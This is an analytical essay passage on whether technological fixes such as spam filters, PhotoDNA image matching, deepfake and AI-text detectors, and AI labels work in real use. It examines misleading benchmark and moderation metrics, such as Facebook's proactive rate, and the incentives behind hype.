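Authentication, sender reputation and content filtering each make the others more useful. Without authentication, a spammer could exploit a bank's good reputation by forging its address. He could also register a new domain, authenticate it correctly and send whatever he liked if receivers didn't track reputation. The content filter handles senders who pass authentication but have no reputation yet.

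Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* shows how strict the reputation test is. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts should keep the share that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%. For a shop that writes to 100,000 customers, 100 complaints are enough to start harming delivery. Since November 2025, Google has also been rejecting more mail from bulk senders who don't meet its technical requirements.

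### How much gets through

Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (October 2023) reported that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* still gives the 99.9% figure. At that rate, up to 15 million unwanted emails a day would get through, or about one per user every five or six months.

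Google's older figures are its most useful because they cover both missed spam and misfiled wanted mail. Somanchi (2015) reported on Gmail's official blog that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder. If a filter that catches 99.9% of spam and misfiles 0.05% of wanted mail received a million messages, 45% of them spam, it would miss 450 spam messages and misfile 275 wanted ones. More than 99.9% of the messages in the spam folder would belong there. Email is unusual because spam is almost as common in real use as in a balanced laboratory test. But even if only 1% of messages were spam, about 95% of those the filter flagged would be spam.

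All of these are Google's figures for its own product, and a provider learns about missed spam mainly when users report it. Other companies' figures need the same caution. For example, Microsoft (2026) publishes a benchmark of email security products in which its own product comes first.

Outside tests support the general picture, though the latest one did not include Gmail. For *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 ordinary emails and 53 newsletters through competing filters over 16 days in May. Nine of the ten full commercial products caught more than 99.3% of the spam and blocked none of the ordinary emails. The tenth caught 93%. Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught only 68% and wrongly blocked 39 ordinary emails, so installing free software isn't enough to get good filtering.

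The commercial results probably overstate how well the industry's products work, because half of the products entered were tested privately and their makers did not release the results. The sample of ordinary mail was also too small to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

Attackers have adapted too. One message in the test passed authentication because it really came from the notification system of Jira, a widely used business tool. The criminal had written a fake warning about a suspended web domain in an ordinary support ticket. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, describes fake renewal notices that scammers add directly to people's calendars, bypassing the mail filter. The nine best products in the May test still caught more than 99.5% of phishing emails, but one convincing message that gets through can cost its victim far more than a thousand advertisements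 would.

### Why filtering kept up

The company that runs a spam filter also delivers the mail, so it can refuse messages and depends much less on others' cooperation than AI labeling does. An AI label has to survive a chain of generators, editing programs and platforms, any of which can lose it. Sender authentication is also a provenance system and has the same basic limit as Content Credentials, because a valid signature shows where a message came from, not that it is honest. But when Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports a Google figure of a further 65% drop after the stricter rules of 2024. No platform has yet refused unsigned photographs, and none could while so few signed ones are in circulation.

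Users also correct spam filters constantly by pressing "Report spam" or "Not spam", and each press helps train the filter. Google (2007) told users that spam was anything they hadn't asked for and didn't want, and that filtering "works because you tell us when it doesn't". By this definition, the recipient decides what counts as spam. People who check a war photograph with a deepfake detector can't decide whether it is real in the same way, and most never find out whether the detector was right.

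Most errors also do little harm and are easy to reverse. A person who finds a hotel confirmation in the spam folder can move it to the inbox, whereas a student wrongly accused of using a chatbot may wait months to be cleared. Rejecting a message outright is more serious because the recipient never sees it, but the sender gets an error code giving the reason and can fix the problem.

### Matching known abuse images

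PhotoDNA, which identifies copies of known child sexual abuse images, succeeded even though a false match could lead a company to report an innocent person to the authorities.

In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Hany Farid (2019) told a committee of the US Congress that the US attorney general had asked technology companies in 2003 to propose a way to remove images of child sexual abuse, and that by 2008 they had done nothing. Farid and researchers at Microsoft then built and deployed PhotoDNA, an image-matching system, within about a year. Farid, who has also criticised platforms over AI labels, blamed the delay on a lack of will.

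In an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid also said the companies had been "trying to solve the wrong problem". Their early requirements included judging an image in under two milliseconds and wrongly classing an innocent one as abuse no more than once in 50 billion times. He said these requirements were impossible to meet with the technology of the time, and still were in 2021. PhotoDNA only checks whether an image is a copy of one that people have already examined, which is much easier.

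PhotoDNA uses a form of perceptual hashing, so it can recognise copies that someone has resized or resaved. It converts a picture to black and white, divides it into squares and measures the shading in each to produce a set of numbers, the picture's fingerprint. A smaller or more compressed copy has nearly the same shading, so its fingerprint is close to the original's. The software compares each upload's fingerprint with those on a list and reports a match when the difference falls below a threshold.

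People judge each file before its fingerprint joins the list. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of abuse, review it at least three times. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that by the end of 2025 the center was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. Matching also spares NCMEC's staff from looking at the same material again. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years.

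According to Farid, PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018. NCMEC received 21.3 million in 2025. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how many children are protected. More than a million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found suspected abuse images in training data and supplied nothing that could identify an offender or victim. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of all reports.

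In December 2020, EU privacy law began to bar companies from voluntarily scanning private messages. Reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. This is good evidence that companies detect more when they scan. It is harder to show that scanning reduces abuse. Breyer, a longstanding opponent of the scanning, points out in the critique *Chat control evaluation report* that the European Commission, in its own 2025 evaluation, could not link scanning to convictions and found the data "insufficient" to judge whether it was proportionate.

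### The uncertain error rate

Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA had an expected error rate of about 1 in 50 billion, the same rate the industry had once required. A document from ICMEC, the international counterpart of NCMEC, gives 1 in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* cites a claim of less than 1 in a trillion and suggests that this figure may mix measurement with mathematical assumptions.

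Farid didn't specify in his testimony whether the 1 in 50 billion chance of a false match applies to each uploaded image or to each comparison with a single fingerprint. He put uploads to Facebook at about a billion a day. If the rate applies to each image, a platform of that size would make one false match every 50 days. If it applies to each comparison, and the platform checks every upload against 12 million fingerprints, there would be about 240,000 false matches a day. Confirming the per-image rate would take hundreds of billions of test images.

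There is little evidence from actual use. My Privacy Blog's *Germany's 2024 Report Exposes Chat Control's Fatal Flaw*, a partisan and second-hand source, reports that LinkedIn confirmed abuse material in only 31 of 75 accounts flagged by matching in late 2021. If that is right, the other 44 were not necessarily accidental matches. A database may contain images that are illegal in one country but not another, or that should never have been added. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* warns that users of these systems must trust the database's integrity, a risk that better fingerprints would not remove.

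So PhotoDNA's success rests much more on years of wide use and a well-defined task than on the famous number. It also depends on access to the images. Farid said that end-to-end encryption would make PhotoDNA "completely ineffective" unless companies adapted it, for instance by computing the fingerprint on the sender's device. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* raises serious doubts about whether current designs are reliable enough for scanning devices on a large scale.

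### Images nobody has seen before

Matching can't find a new image until someone has reviewed it and added its fingerprint to a list. AI generators make this limit more serious because they can keep producing new material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

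Finding new images requires a classifier to assess what a picture shows, and mistakes by such classifiers have hurt people. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his toddler's infection for a doctor. Police investigated him and found no crime, but Google refused to restore his account. The classifier may have correctly identified what was visible in the photographs, but it had no way to determine why he took them.

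Farid illustrated the gap between the two methods with a Facebook system that told broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since accuracy on a two-way test is not a false match rate, and image classifiers have improved a lot since 2019. But his point about scale still holds. On a service with a billion uploads a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged only one innocent picture in 1,000 would flag about a million daily, far too many to justify closing accounts automatically.

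European lawmakers are now arguing over the same boundary. The exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026, and in July the EU restored it until 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. In talks on permanent rules, negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. But in late November they still disagreed about whether companies may scan for new material and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

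### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In December 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science and innovation policy, published an essay in Nature on how to recognise problems that technology can fix. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution.
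2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Their model case is vaccination. A vaccine contains most of what is needed to prevent a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Researchers can also see fairly easily whether vaccinated people fall ill, and they have had a working vaccine to improve on for two centuries. Teaching children to read meets none of these three conditions. The result depends on teachers, homes and schools, and there is no lasting agreement on the best method.

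The table applies the rules to the two successes and to six information fixes with weaker records.

| Fix | Embodies cause and effect | Uncontroversial criteria | Existing core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Yes: unwanted mail stays out of the inbox | Mostly: recipients decide | Yes |
| Matching known abuse images | Yes, for copies | Yes: same image or not | Partly: hashing existed, but robust matching needed work |
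| Blockchain news records | No: an unaltered story may be false | For the record, yes; for trust, no | Yes |
| Signed metadata and watermarks | Partly: only if toolmakers and platforms cooperate | Yes, for whether a label appears | Yes |
| Fact-checking before chatbots | Only for repeated claims | Partly | Partly: good at matching, poor at verdicts |
| Chatbots as fact-checkers | Partly: evidence may not exist yet | No: professionals often disagree | Yes |
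| Deepfake detectors | Partly: they find AI traces, not deception | Mostly, except for light edits | Yes, but generators keep changing |
| AI-text detectors | Partly: a score doesn't show a broken rule | Partly: mixed writing has no agreed label | Yes, in the newer tools |

The first rule separates the cases best. Spam filters and image matching act directly on what people want to stop, while most of the other fixes produce information and rely on someone else to do something useful with it. But whoever assigned these ratings already knew how each case turned out, so the table can illustrate the rules but can't test them.

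The third rule hardly separates the fixes that worked from those that failed. Blockchain projects had sound hashes and signatures to build on, and deepfake detectors had a mature science of image recognition. PhotoDNA arguably had less to start from than either. The second rule is weak for a different reason, because a fix can have a clear criterion at the wrong level. Anyone can check whether Instagram labelled an AI image, but Instagram did not label more of them as a result.

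Whether a technology passes also depends on how one states the problem. PhotoDNA passes the first rule if the aim is to stop people sharing known images, but fails it if the aim is to end child abuse. ANSA's blockchain does fairly well at proving what the agency published, but badly as a cure for fake news. A promoter could therefore pass the test by describing the problem narrowly, then advertise the result as a solution to the broad one. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz seem right to treat the original rules as a broad heuristic and to propose using them to screen technologies within a longer selection process.

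The rules also leave out who controls the channel and whether an opponent is trying to get round the fix, and both mattered a great deal here. Gmail could force reluctant senders to authenticate their email, while C2PA has had to persuade platforms one at a time. PhotoDNA has a clear cause and effect, but it can't find images in encrypted messages because it can't read them.

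## Why test results overstated performance in use

Most of the fixes that disappointed had done well in some test. Intel measured FakeCatcher's accuracy at 96%, open deepfake detectors scored almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks, and even Workado's 98.3% came from a real experiment. These results overstated performance in use for five recurring reasons: developers tested on data unlike the real data, opponents adapted after release, companies chose a denominator or threshold that made the results look better, testers examined one component instead of the whole chain, and researchers measured accuracy rather than the effect on people.

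### The presumption that systems work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a wider explanation of why so few people looked for such gaps. It argues that scholars and policymakers, as well as sellers, presume that AI systems work and go straight to debating whether their use is fair or explainable. Audits of hiring software, for example, check mainly that it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions. Critics can make the same mistake, as when many feared Cambridge Analytica's power over voters, although its product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning personality scores to individuals.

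Raji and colleagues sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, taken from a database that journalists had compiled. Such a database can't show how often AI systems fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked. Their claim that there is no need to weigh the pros and cons of a product that doesn't work is also too simple for detectors, which can partly work. Hive, for instance, was good at ranking fakes above real pictures but missed most of the fakes at the test's threshold. Still, they are right to ask whether a product works before asking how to use it. A university should find out how often a text detector is wrong about its own students' essays before it debates what to do with the scores.

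### Test data unlike real data

Researchers often split one collection of examples in two, train a system on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then have the same generators, file formats and subjects, so any quirk that helps in training also helps on the test. Open deepfake detectors did little better than guessing on files that people had found suspicious, which lacked those quirks.

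Testing on artificially damaged examples doesn't solve the problem. Raji and colleagues cite Taori and others, who found that image-recognition models tested this way still performed poorly under real changes in lighting or pose. They also describe a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated in other hospital settings.

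To reveal the gap between test results and performance in use, developers would need a random sample from where the tool is used, labelled by people with independent evidence. Labelling such a sample is expensive when the target is rare. If 1% of posts are fake, reviewers have to label about 10,000 to find 100 fakes, and an estimate of the true positive rate from 100 fakes still has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

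### What benchmarks are for

Researchers can fairly reply that early benchmarks are meant to guide research, not forecast performance in use. A fixed test is inexpensive to run, repeatable and the same for everyone. It is useful if it shows which of two methods is better, even if it doesn't predict how many mistakes a product will make. The FEVER paper claimed little more than this for its test.

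This defence clears many benchmark designers of overpromising. But a benchmark can guide research only if progress on it carries over to other data. Liao and others, cited by Raji and colleagues, call this external validity. In Facebook's deepfake competition, even the rankings did not carry over well to unseen videos. In fact-checking, models scored better on datasets with leaked evidence by picking up other sites' verdicts, so the scores are a poor guide for anyone building a system to check new claims.

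Companies also use benchmark scores to sell products, which requires new evidence even when the scores are good enough for comparing methods. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when they judged whole documents or used expert translators for the comparison. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that Microsoft's press material still displayed the claim prominently.

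### Opponents who adapt after release

Developers usually test a detector before release on fakes whose makers have never seen it. After release, forgers can try several methods and keep whichever one evades the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fakes made with one tool but only 20% of those made with another. If nine in ten fakes come from the first tool, it catches 87.5% overall. If forgers switch, so that nine in ten come from the second, the same detector catches 27.5%. Students can make a similar switch by buying humanizers, which reword AI-generated text to evade detection.

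Facebook's moderators faced the same problem, because AI works best on data that changes little over time, and hate speech and disinformation keep changing (Fortune, 2021). Facebook's systems helped put warnings on more than 180 million items in the United States between March 2020 and that year's election. That number reflects how much material needed warnings as much as how well the software worked.

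Developers can measure this weakness by giving testers access to the detector and time to beat it, then repeating the test on new material after release. The testers need to behave like real opponents. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted some research on "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model fail, for ignoring what attackers are likely to do. For example, a laboratory that tests only invisible changes to pixels may miss that a forger could evade the detector by taking a screenshot.

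### Thresholds and denominators

A vendor can defend its product at one confidence threshold while its customers use another. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting. The software wrongly matched 28 of them to people in a database of police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and had put its advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

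The mix of test items can also make a system look better than it is. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts right and wrong answers in both classes. A program that calls every image fake scores 0, meaning no skill. Vendors could prevent both kinds of confusion by publishing the true and false positive rates at the default threshold.

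### Facebook's proactive rate

Facebook's figures for hate speech show how much a percentage depends on its denominator. According to the U.S. Senate record, Mark Zuckerberg told two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 that AI systems flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaida content "that we take down" before any human saw it. He was more cautious about hate speech, saying he expected to have tools that could handle some of its nuances in five to ten years.

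Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes Zuckerberg telling a House committee the next day that AI could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system" before a human flagged it. That is a far larger claim, because it includes content that Facebook never found.

Facebook published the same kind of figure for hate speech and called it the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines this as the number of items the company found and acted on before users reported them, divided by the total it acted on. The rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when Facebook first published it to more than 97% in 2021.

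That year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and journalists. In one that Kissane quotes, employees estimated that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, and wrote that more rigorous earlier estimates were closer to 3%. For violence and incitement, the figure was about 0.6%. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a study that gives similar figures but describes Facebook as "the best in the world at it".

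A platform can have a proactive rate above 90% while removing only a few percent of hateful messages. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 50, of which software found 48 before any user complained. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, because it leaves out the 950 messages that stay up. The removal rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The proactive rate can rise while moderation gets worse. Suppose the software still finds 48 messages, and reviewers remove another 155 after users complain. The proactive rate is then 48 out of 203, or 23.6%, and Facebook removes 20.3% of the hate speech. If reviewers then ignore nearly all complaints and remove only two messages because of them, the proactive rate rises to 96%, while total removals fall by three-quarters.

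Something like this happened at Facebook, though probably on a smaller scale. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which republished part of a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that two years earlier the company had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful than it was. Facebook had also built new detection software since 2016, so the changes to how it handled complaints may not explain all of the apparent improvement.

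Several news outlets misread the proactive rate. In passages from 2020 that Kissane collects, Ars Technica wrote that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it, and Bloomberg wrote that the company found and eliminated about 95% of violations with software. If the internal estimates were right, the true share was at most about 5%.

The internal estimates also warrant caution. Haugen disclosed documents that contradicted the company's public statements, and the public has seen many of them only in excerpts. According to the Journal, the 3% to 5% was a share of views of hate speech, not of posts. These shares could differ considerably, since a post that software deletes before anyone sees it has no views.

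### Prevalence and mistaken removals

Facebook objected that its critics were using the wrong measure. Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued for prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. He added that counting deletions misses the suspected hate speech that Facebook's software shows to fewer people. He wrote that the company deleted posts automatically only when it was very confident, because it might otherwise silence people who were describing or condemning hate speech.

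| Measure | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Items found before a user report ÷ all items acted on | Over 97% for hate speech (2021) |
| Removal rate | Hateful posts removed ÷ all hateful posts | Under 5% (internal estimate, 2021) |
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech ÷ all content views | About 0.05% (2021) |
| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Over 90% on Facebook, for all rules (2025) |

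Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure of what users see, because it includes whatever the software missed. But many people can encounter hate speech even when its prevalence is low. If hateful posts reached everyone evenly at a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who viewed 500 posts a day would have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one each week. Abril (2020), in *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*, reported an estimate by the Anti-Defamation League, an anti-hate group, that each year daily users saw more than half a trillion posts containing hate speech.

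Prevalence also depends on what the company's rules forbid. In *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Bejar (2023) reproduces an email he sent Zuckerberg in October 2021 while consulting at Instagram. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. His example was a stranger who told his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen", which was far from breaking any rule. Bad experiences include much more than hate speech, so the survey doesn't contradict the prevalence figure, but it shows that a company could greatly reduce rule-breaking without preventing most of what upsets people.

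Reviewers decide which sampled posts break the rules, so a change in their training can look like a change in the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason nudity on Instagram appeared to increase from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta also announced in the report that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violations as the software that removes posts, prevalence will look too low.

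Outside scrutiny did not settle which measure the public needed. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) describes a review by experts whom Facebook had appointed. They judged both prevalence and the proactive rate reasonable, but also recommended that the company publish how accurate its enforcement was. Meta's later *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) addressed whether the company had calculated its figures according to its own criteria. A figure can meet those criteria and still mislead people who don't know how it is defined.

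Meta's first worldwide figures for mistaken removals, published in December 2025 in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The company said that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted were removed by mistake. The second rate is much lower because it covers everything posted, and Meta removes less than 1% of that. The first rate is the relevant one for someone whose post has been removed. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

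Precision also needs to be reported with a second figure, because a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. Earlier in 2025, Meta announced that it had halved its enforcement mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content meanwhile rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes.

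None of these published measures gives the share of rule-breaking posts that Meta removes. That share would have shown how much rule-breaking content the proactive rate leaves out, and the company's own employees had estimated it by 2019.

### One component and the whole chain

A component can work perfectly and still change very little if other steps fail, as when platforms lose or ignore the valid records attached to AI images. In another example, from Bejar's email, 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported it, and 2% of those who reported it had the content taken down. Out of 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 would report it and two would see the content removed. Even if reviewers upheld every report, only 98 more people would benefit, because the other 9,900 never reported anything. Many of the 9,900 had probably seen nothing that broke a rule, so better enforcement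 alone would not have helped them either.

Users may also give a component material that its developers never intended it to process. Raji and colleagues cite records showing that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Accuracy measured on clear photographs would not apply to those searches.

A tester can measure the whole chain by putting in known items and counting the results at the other end, as Indicator did when it posted AI images and counted how many were labeled. Weighting the count by audience also helps. Wack and Warren found that 3.3% of questioned posts on X displayed a Community Note, but those posts had 5.3% of the likes, so counting posts alone understates the share of the audience the notes reached.

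### Accuracy and the effect on people

DeVerna and colleagues found in their 2023 chatbot experiment that an accurate verdict can still leave people no better informed. Labels can also influence what people believe about unlabeled items.

In a 2020 experiment that Wack and Warren summarise, Pennycook and colleagues showed that labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. A reader who sees warnings on some stories may assume that someone has checked the rest and found nothing wrong.

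Even a small effect of this kind could cancel out the benefit of the labels when most falsehoods have none. Only 7% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note. If each note reduced belief in its post by 20 percentage points, average belief across all the false posts would fall by 1.4 points. That gain would disappear if belief in the other 93% rose by about 1.5 points. An audit of the notes would not detect the problem, because every note would still be accurate.

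Wack and Warren also cite reviews that found warning labels can reduce belief in false claims and sharing of them. The size of the implied truth effect on a real platform is uncertain, since people there see far more items than in an experiment and may not notice which ones lack a label.

In survey experiments that Hoes and colleagues published in 2024, fact-checking, media literacy training and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made factual information seem less credible. A study that measures belief only in the labelled falsehoods would miss this excess doubt, as well as the implied truth effect, which comes from too little doubt. If belief in false stories falls from 30% to 20% while belief in true ones falls from 60% to 50%, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The risk is real because people are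 already worse at recognising true news than false news, according to a meta-analysis of 67 articles that Wack and Warren cite.

Labels for AI-made images could mislead viewers in two ways, although evidence about false headlines may not apply to them. Viewers may reject an accurate chart because it is labelled as AI-made. And when a platform fails to label most AI images, people who have learned to look for the label may mistake the unlabelled ones for photographs.

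Platforms could measure these effects by showing labels to one randomly chosen group of users and withholding them from another. Researchers would then compare what the two groups believe about the same set of posts. The set would include true and false posts that the first group sees with labels, and true and false posts that it sees without them.

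## Who gains from large claims

Developers usually promise that a fix will work before they have anything to test, because they need money and partners first. If a company has promised that labels will help, an experiment that withholds them from some users could be awkward, because it might show that the labels do no good.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

In the early 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, followed engineers who were developing membranes to filter liquids and gases. He found that they often started with a field that looked promising, rather than with a specific problem, which is where engineers are usually thought to start. They kept asking what Shell or the Japanese government was planning, because nobody wanted to fall behind. When each newcomer invested, this persuaded others that the field was real. One interviewee took van Lente's research as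 a sign that membranes must be important.

Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues (2006) called this approach *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* in a journal editorial. In outline, a promise first attracts money and allies, who then turn it into specific requirements and plan around them. By then, withdrawing the promise would let down everyone who relied on it, so its promoters tend to adjust the claim or ask for more time. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying for something nobody has yet shown to be useful.

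AI labelling went through each of these steps. First, AI companies made commitments to the White House and platforms made pledges. Legislators then made marking a legal duty. California required marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, and kept that requirement after Microsoft's researchers warned that current technology could not meet it. Camera makers are now preparing for a duty that begins in 2028, so an official who decided that marks don't help would have to undo plans across several industries.

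This sequence fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the companies' promises caused the laws. Legislators may have wanted marks anyway.

### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of what happens to large promises comes from Gartner, the consultancy that predicted blockchain would authenticate up to 30% of the world's news and video. Gartner describes five phases in its Hype Cycle:

1. Innovation Trigger: a possible breakthrough gets publicity, often before a usable product exists.
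2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: a few success stories circulate, often alongside many failures.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: experiments disappoint, interest fades and some producers fail.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: improved versions appear and more companies pay for trials.
5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

The curve is comforting to anyone whose product is failing, because it makes failure look like a stage on the way to success. Gerard, the blockchain critic, complains that advocates of failed technologies use it to argue that those technologies are bound to succeed.

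TechCentral.ie's *How blockchain will kill fake news* (2019) reported that blockchain had entered Gartner's trough because most experiments had fallen short of expectations. It then said that the technology was expected to climb out by 2023, the target year of Gartner's forecast about news. Gartner also pointed to the New York Times's blockchain project. The newspaper had promised very little, but its experiment lent support to a much bolder claim, much as van Lente's research had done for membranes.

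Studies have cast doubt on the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth looking for, but within other models of how technologies develop.

The Economist extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, using Gartner's placements of dozens of technologies and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others succeed without a crash, and six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. A technology in the trough in 2019 therefore had about a 40% chance of ever recovering, and a lower chance of doing so within four years. The estimate is rough because Gartner chooses which technologies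 to track and where to place each one.

Gartner reserves its Hype Cycle research for paying clients, so it benefits commercially when clients feel they need to understand a technology. Gartner's *Deepfake Detection Market* predicts that more than 70% of all digital content will be synthetic by 2027 and calls detection a "core business requirement". The prediction may be right, but it would be hard to check without knowing whether the 70% refers to files, words or hours of video.

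### Researchers

The best measurements of what promotional language might earn come from research grants. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counts how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appear in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and 3,210 to two American agencies. Unlike most earlier research, it covers rejected applications as well as successful ones.

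An application to the Danish foundation with one promotional word in 100, the typical density, had a predicted 14.8% chance of success. The chance was about 20% at two words in 100 and about 11% with almost none. These figures adjust for the applicant's publication record, the length and style of the text, and several other factors.

The difference is large, but it is an association, and the promotional words may be partly deserved. Applications that used more of them also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, which Peng and colleagues used as a stand-in for citations. Funders may also encourage this language. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* found 138 of the same 139 words in calls for applications from the National Institutes of Health, one of the two American agencies.

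These applications came from many sciences, so they can't show why any particular fact-checking researcher overclaimed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues only guess at why so many fact-checking papers were vague, and say a proper answer would require interviewing the people who wrote them. Most of the reasons they suggest are innocent. Researchers may put less effort into introductions than into results, find the psychology of misinformation daunting to read, or be so invested in a method that its usefulness seems obvious to them.

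### Start-ups

The gain to start-ups is easier to document because some of them use the claims to sell their products. Workado advertised its detector with the 98% figure, and truthful advertising would have required it to disclose how poorly the detector did outside academic writing. The regulator's complaint doesn't show whether the company's managers believed the figure.

A start-up also gains when an analyst names its market. Gartner's *Emerging Tech AI Vendor Race* (2026) defines a "disinformation security" market and lists companies in it. It includes the claim that "we have effectively entered a world without truth", which is as sweeping as anything a vendor could say. Pindrop, one of the listed companies, hosts a copy of the note on its website, where buyers can read a consultancy's account of the threat from a company that sells protection against it.

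Boasting can also backfire. Consultants who coach start-ups for meetings with analysts warn them against phrases such as "game changer" and "industry leading", because experienced analysts suspect there is little behind them. ScamAI advertised "industry-leading accuracy", presumably to less experienced buyers.

### Platforms, legislators and newsrooms

Nick Clegg publicly justified Meta's pledge in February 2024 by saying that its users had "told us they appreciate transparency" about AI-made images, in a statement that Indicator quotes. A less flattering explanation is that companies hoped to prevent or soften regulation. The timing fits, since legislators in California and the European Union were settling binding rules that year, but the evidence is circumstantial.

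Meta would have strengthened the case for regulating sooner if it had said in 2024 that it could label only images whose makers attached the right metadata, and only when that metadata survived. Claire Leibowicz of the non-profit Partnership on AI told Indicator that platforms should explain technical obstacles openly so that others could help. She asked them not to use complexity "as a shield for inaction or oversell capabilities".

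Facebook's knowledge of its record on hate speech is better documented. Leaked documents show that the company had its employees' unflattering estimates while it was publicising the proactive rate. They don't show why it kept those estimates private.

Legislators can require by law that content carry a mark, and a regulator can check compliance without ruling on what is true. This is a legitimate reason to favor marks, but it also gives legislators an incentive to overlook their weaknesses. A bill that openly accepted easily removed marks would have been harder to present as protection against deepfakes. California's legislators acknowledged in their bill that the technology was immature, but any explanation of why they kept the strict wording is inference.

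The Italian news agency ANSA had a documented reason to act visibly. People had called about false stories under its name, and the sticker on every article gave its chief executive an answer for them, regardless of how many readers used it. The New York Times shows that a newsroom can act visibly without overpromising.

Journalists can also gain from other people's promises. TechCentral.ie ran a headline claiming that blockchain "will kill fake news", which went well beyond Gartner's forecast. The larger claim probably attracted more readers, but whether that was the motive is again a guess.

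### Solutionism as an explanation

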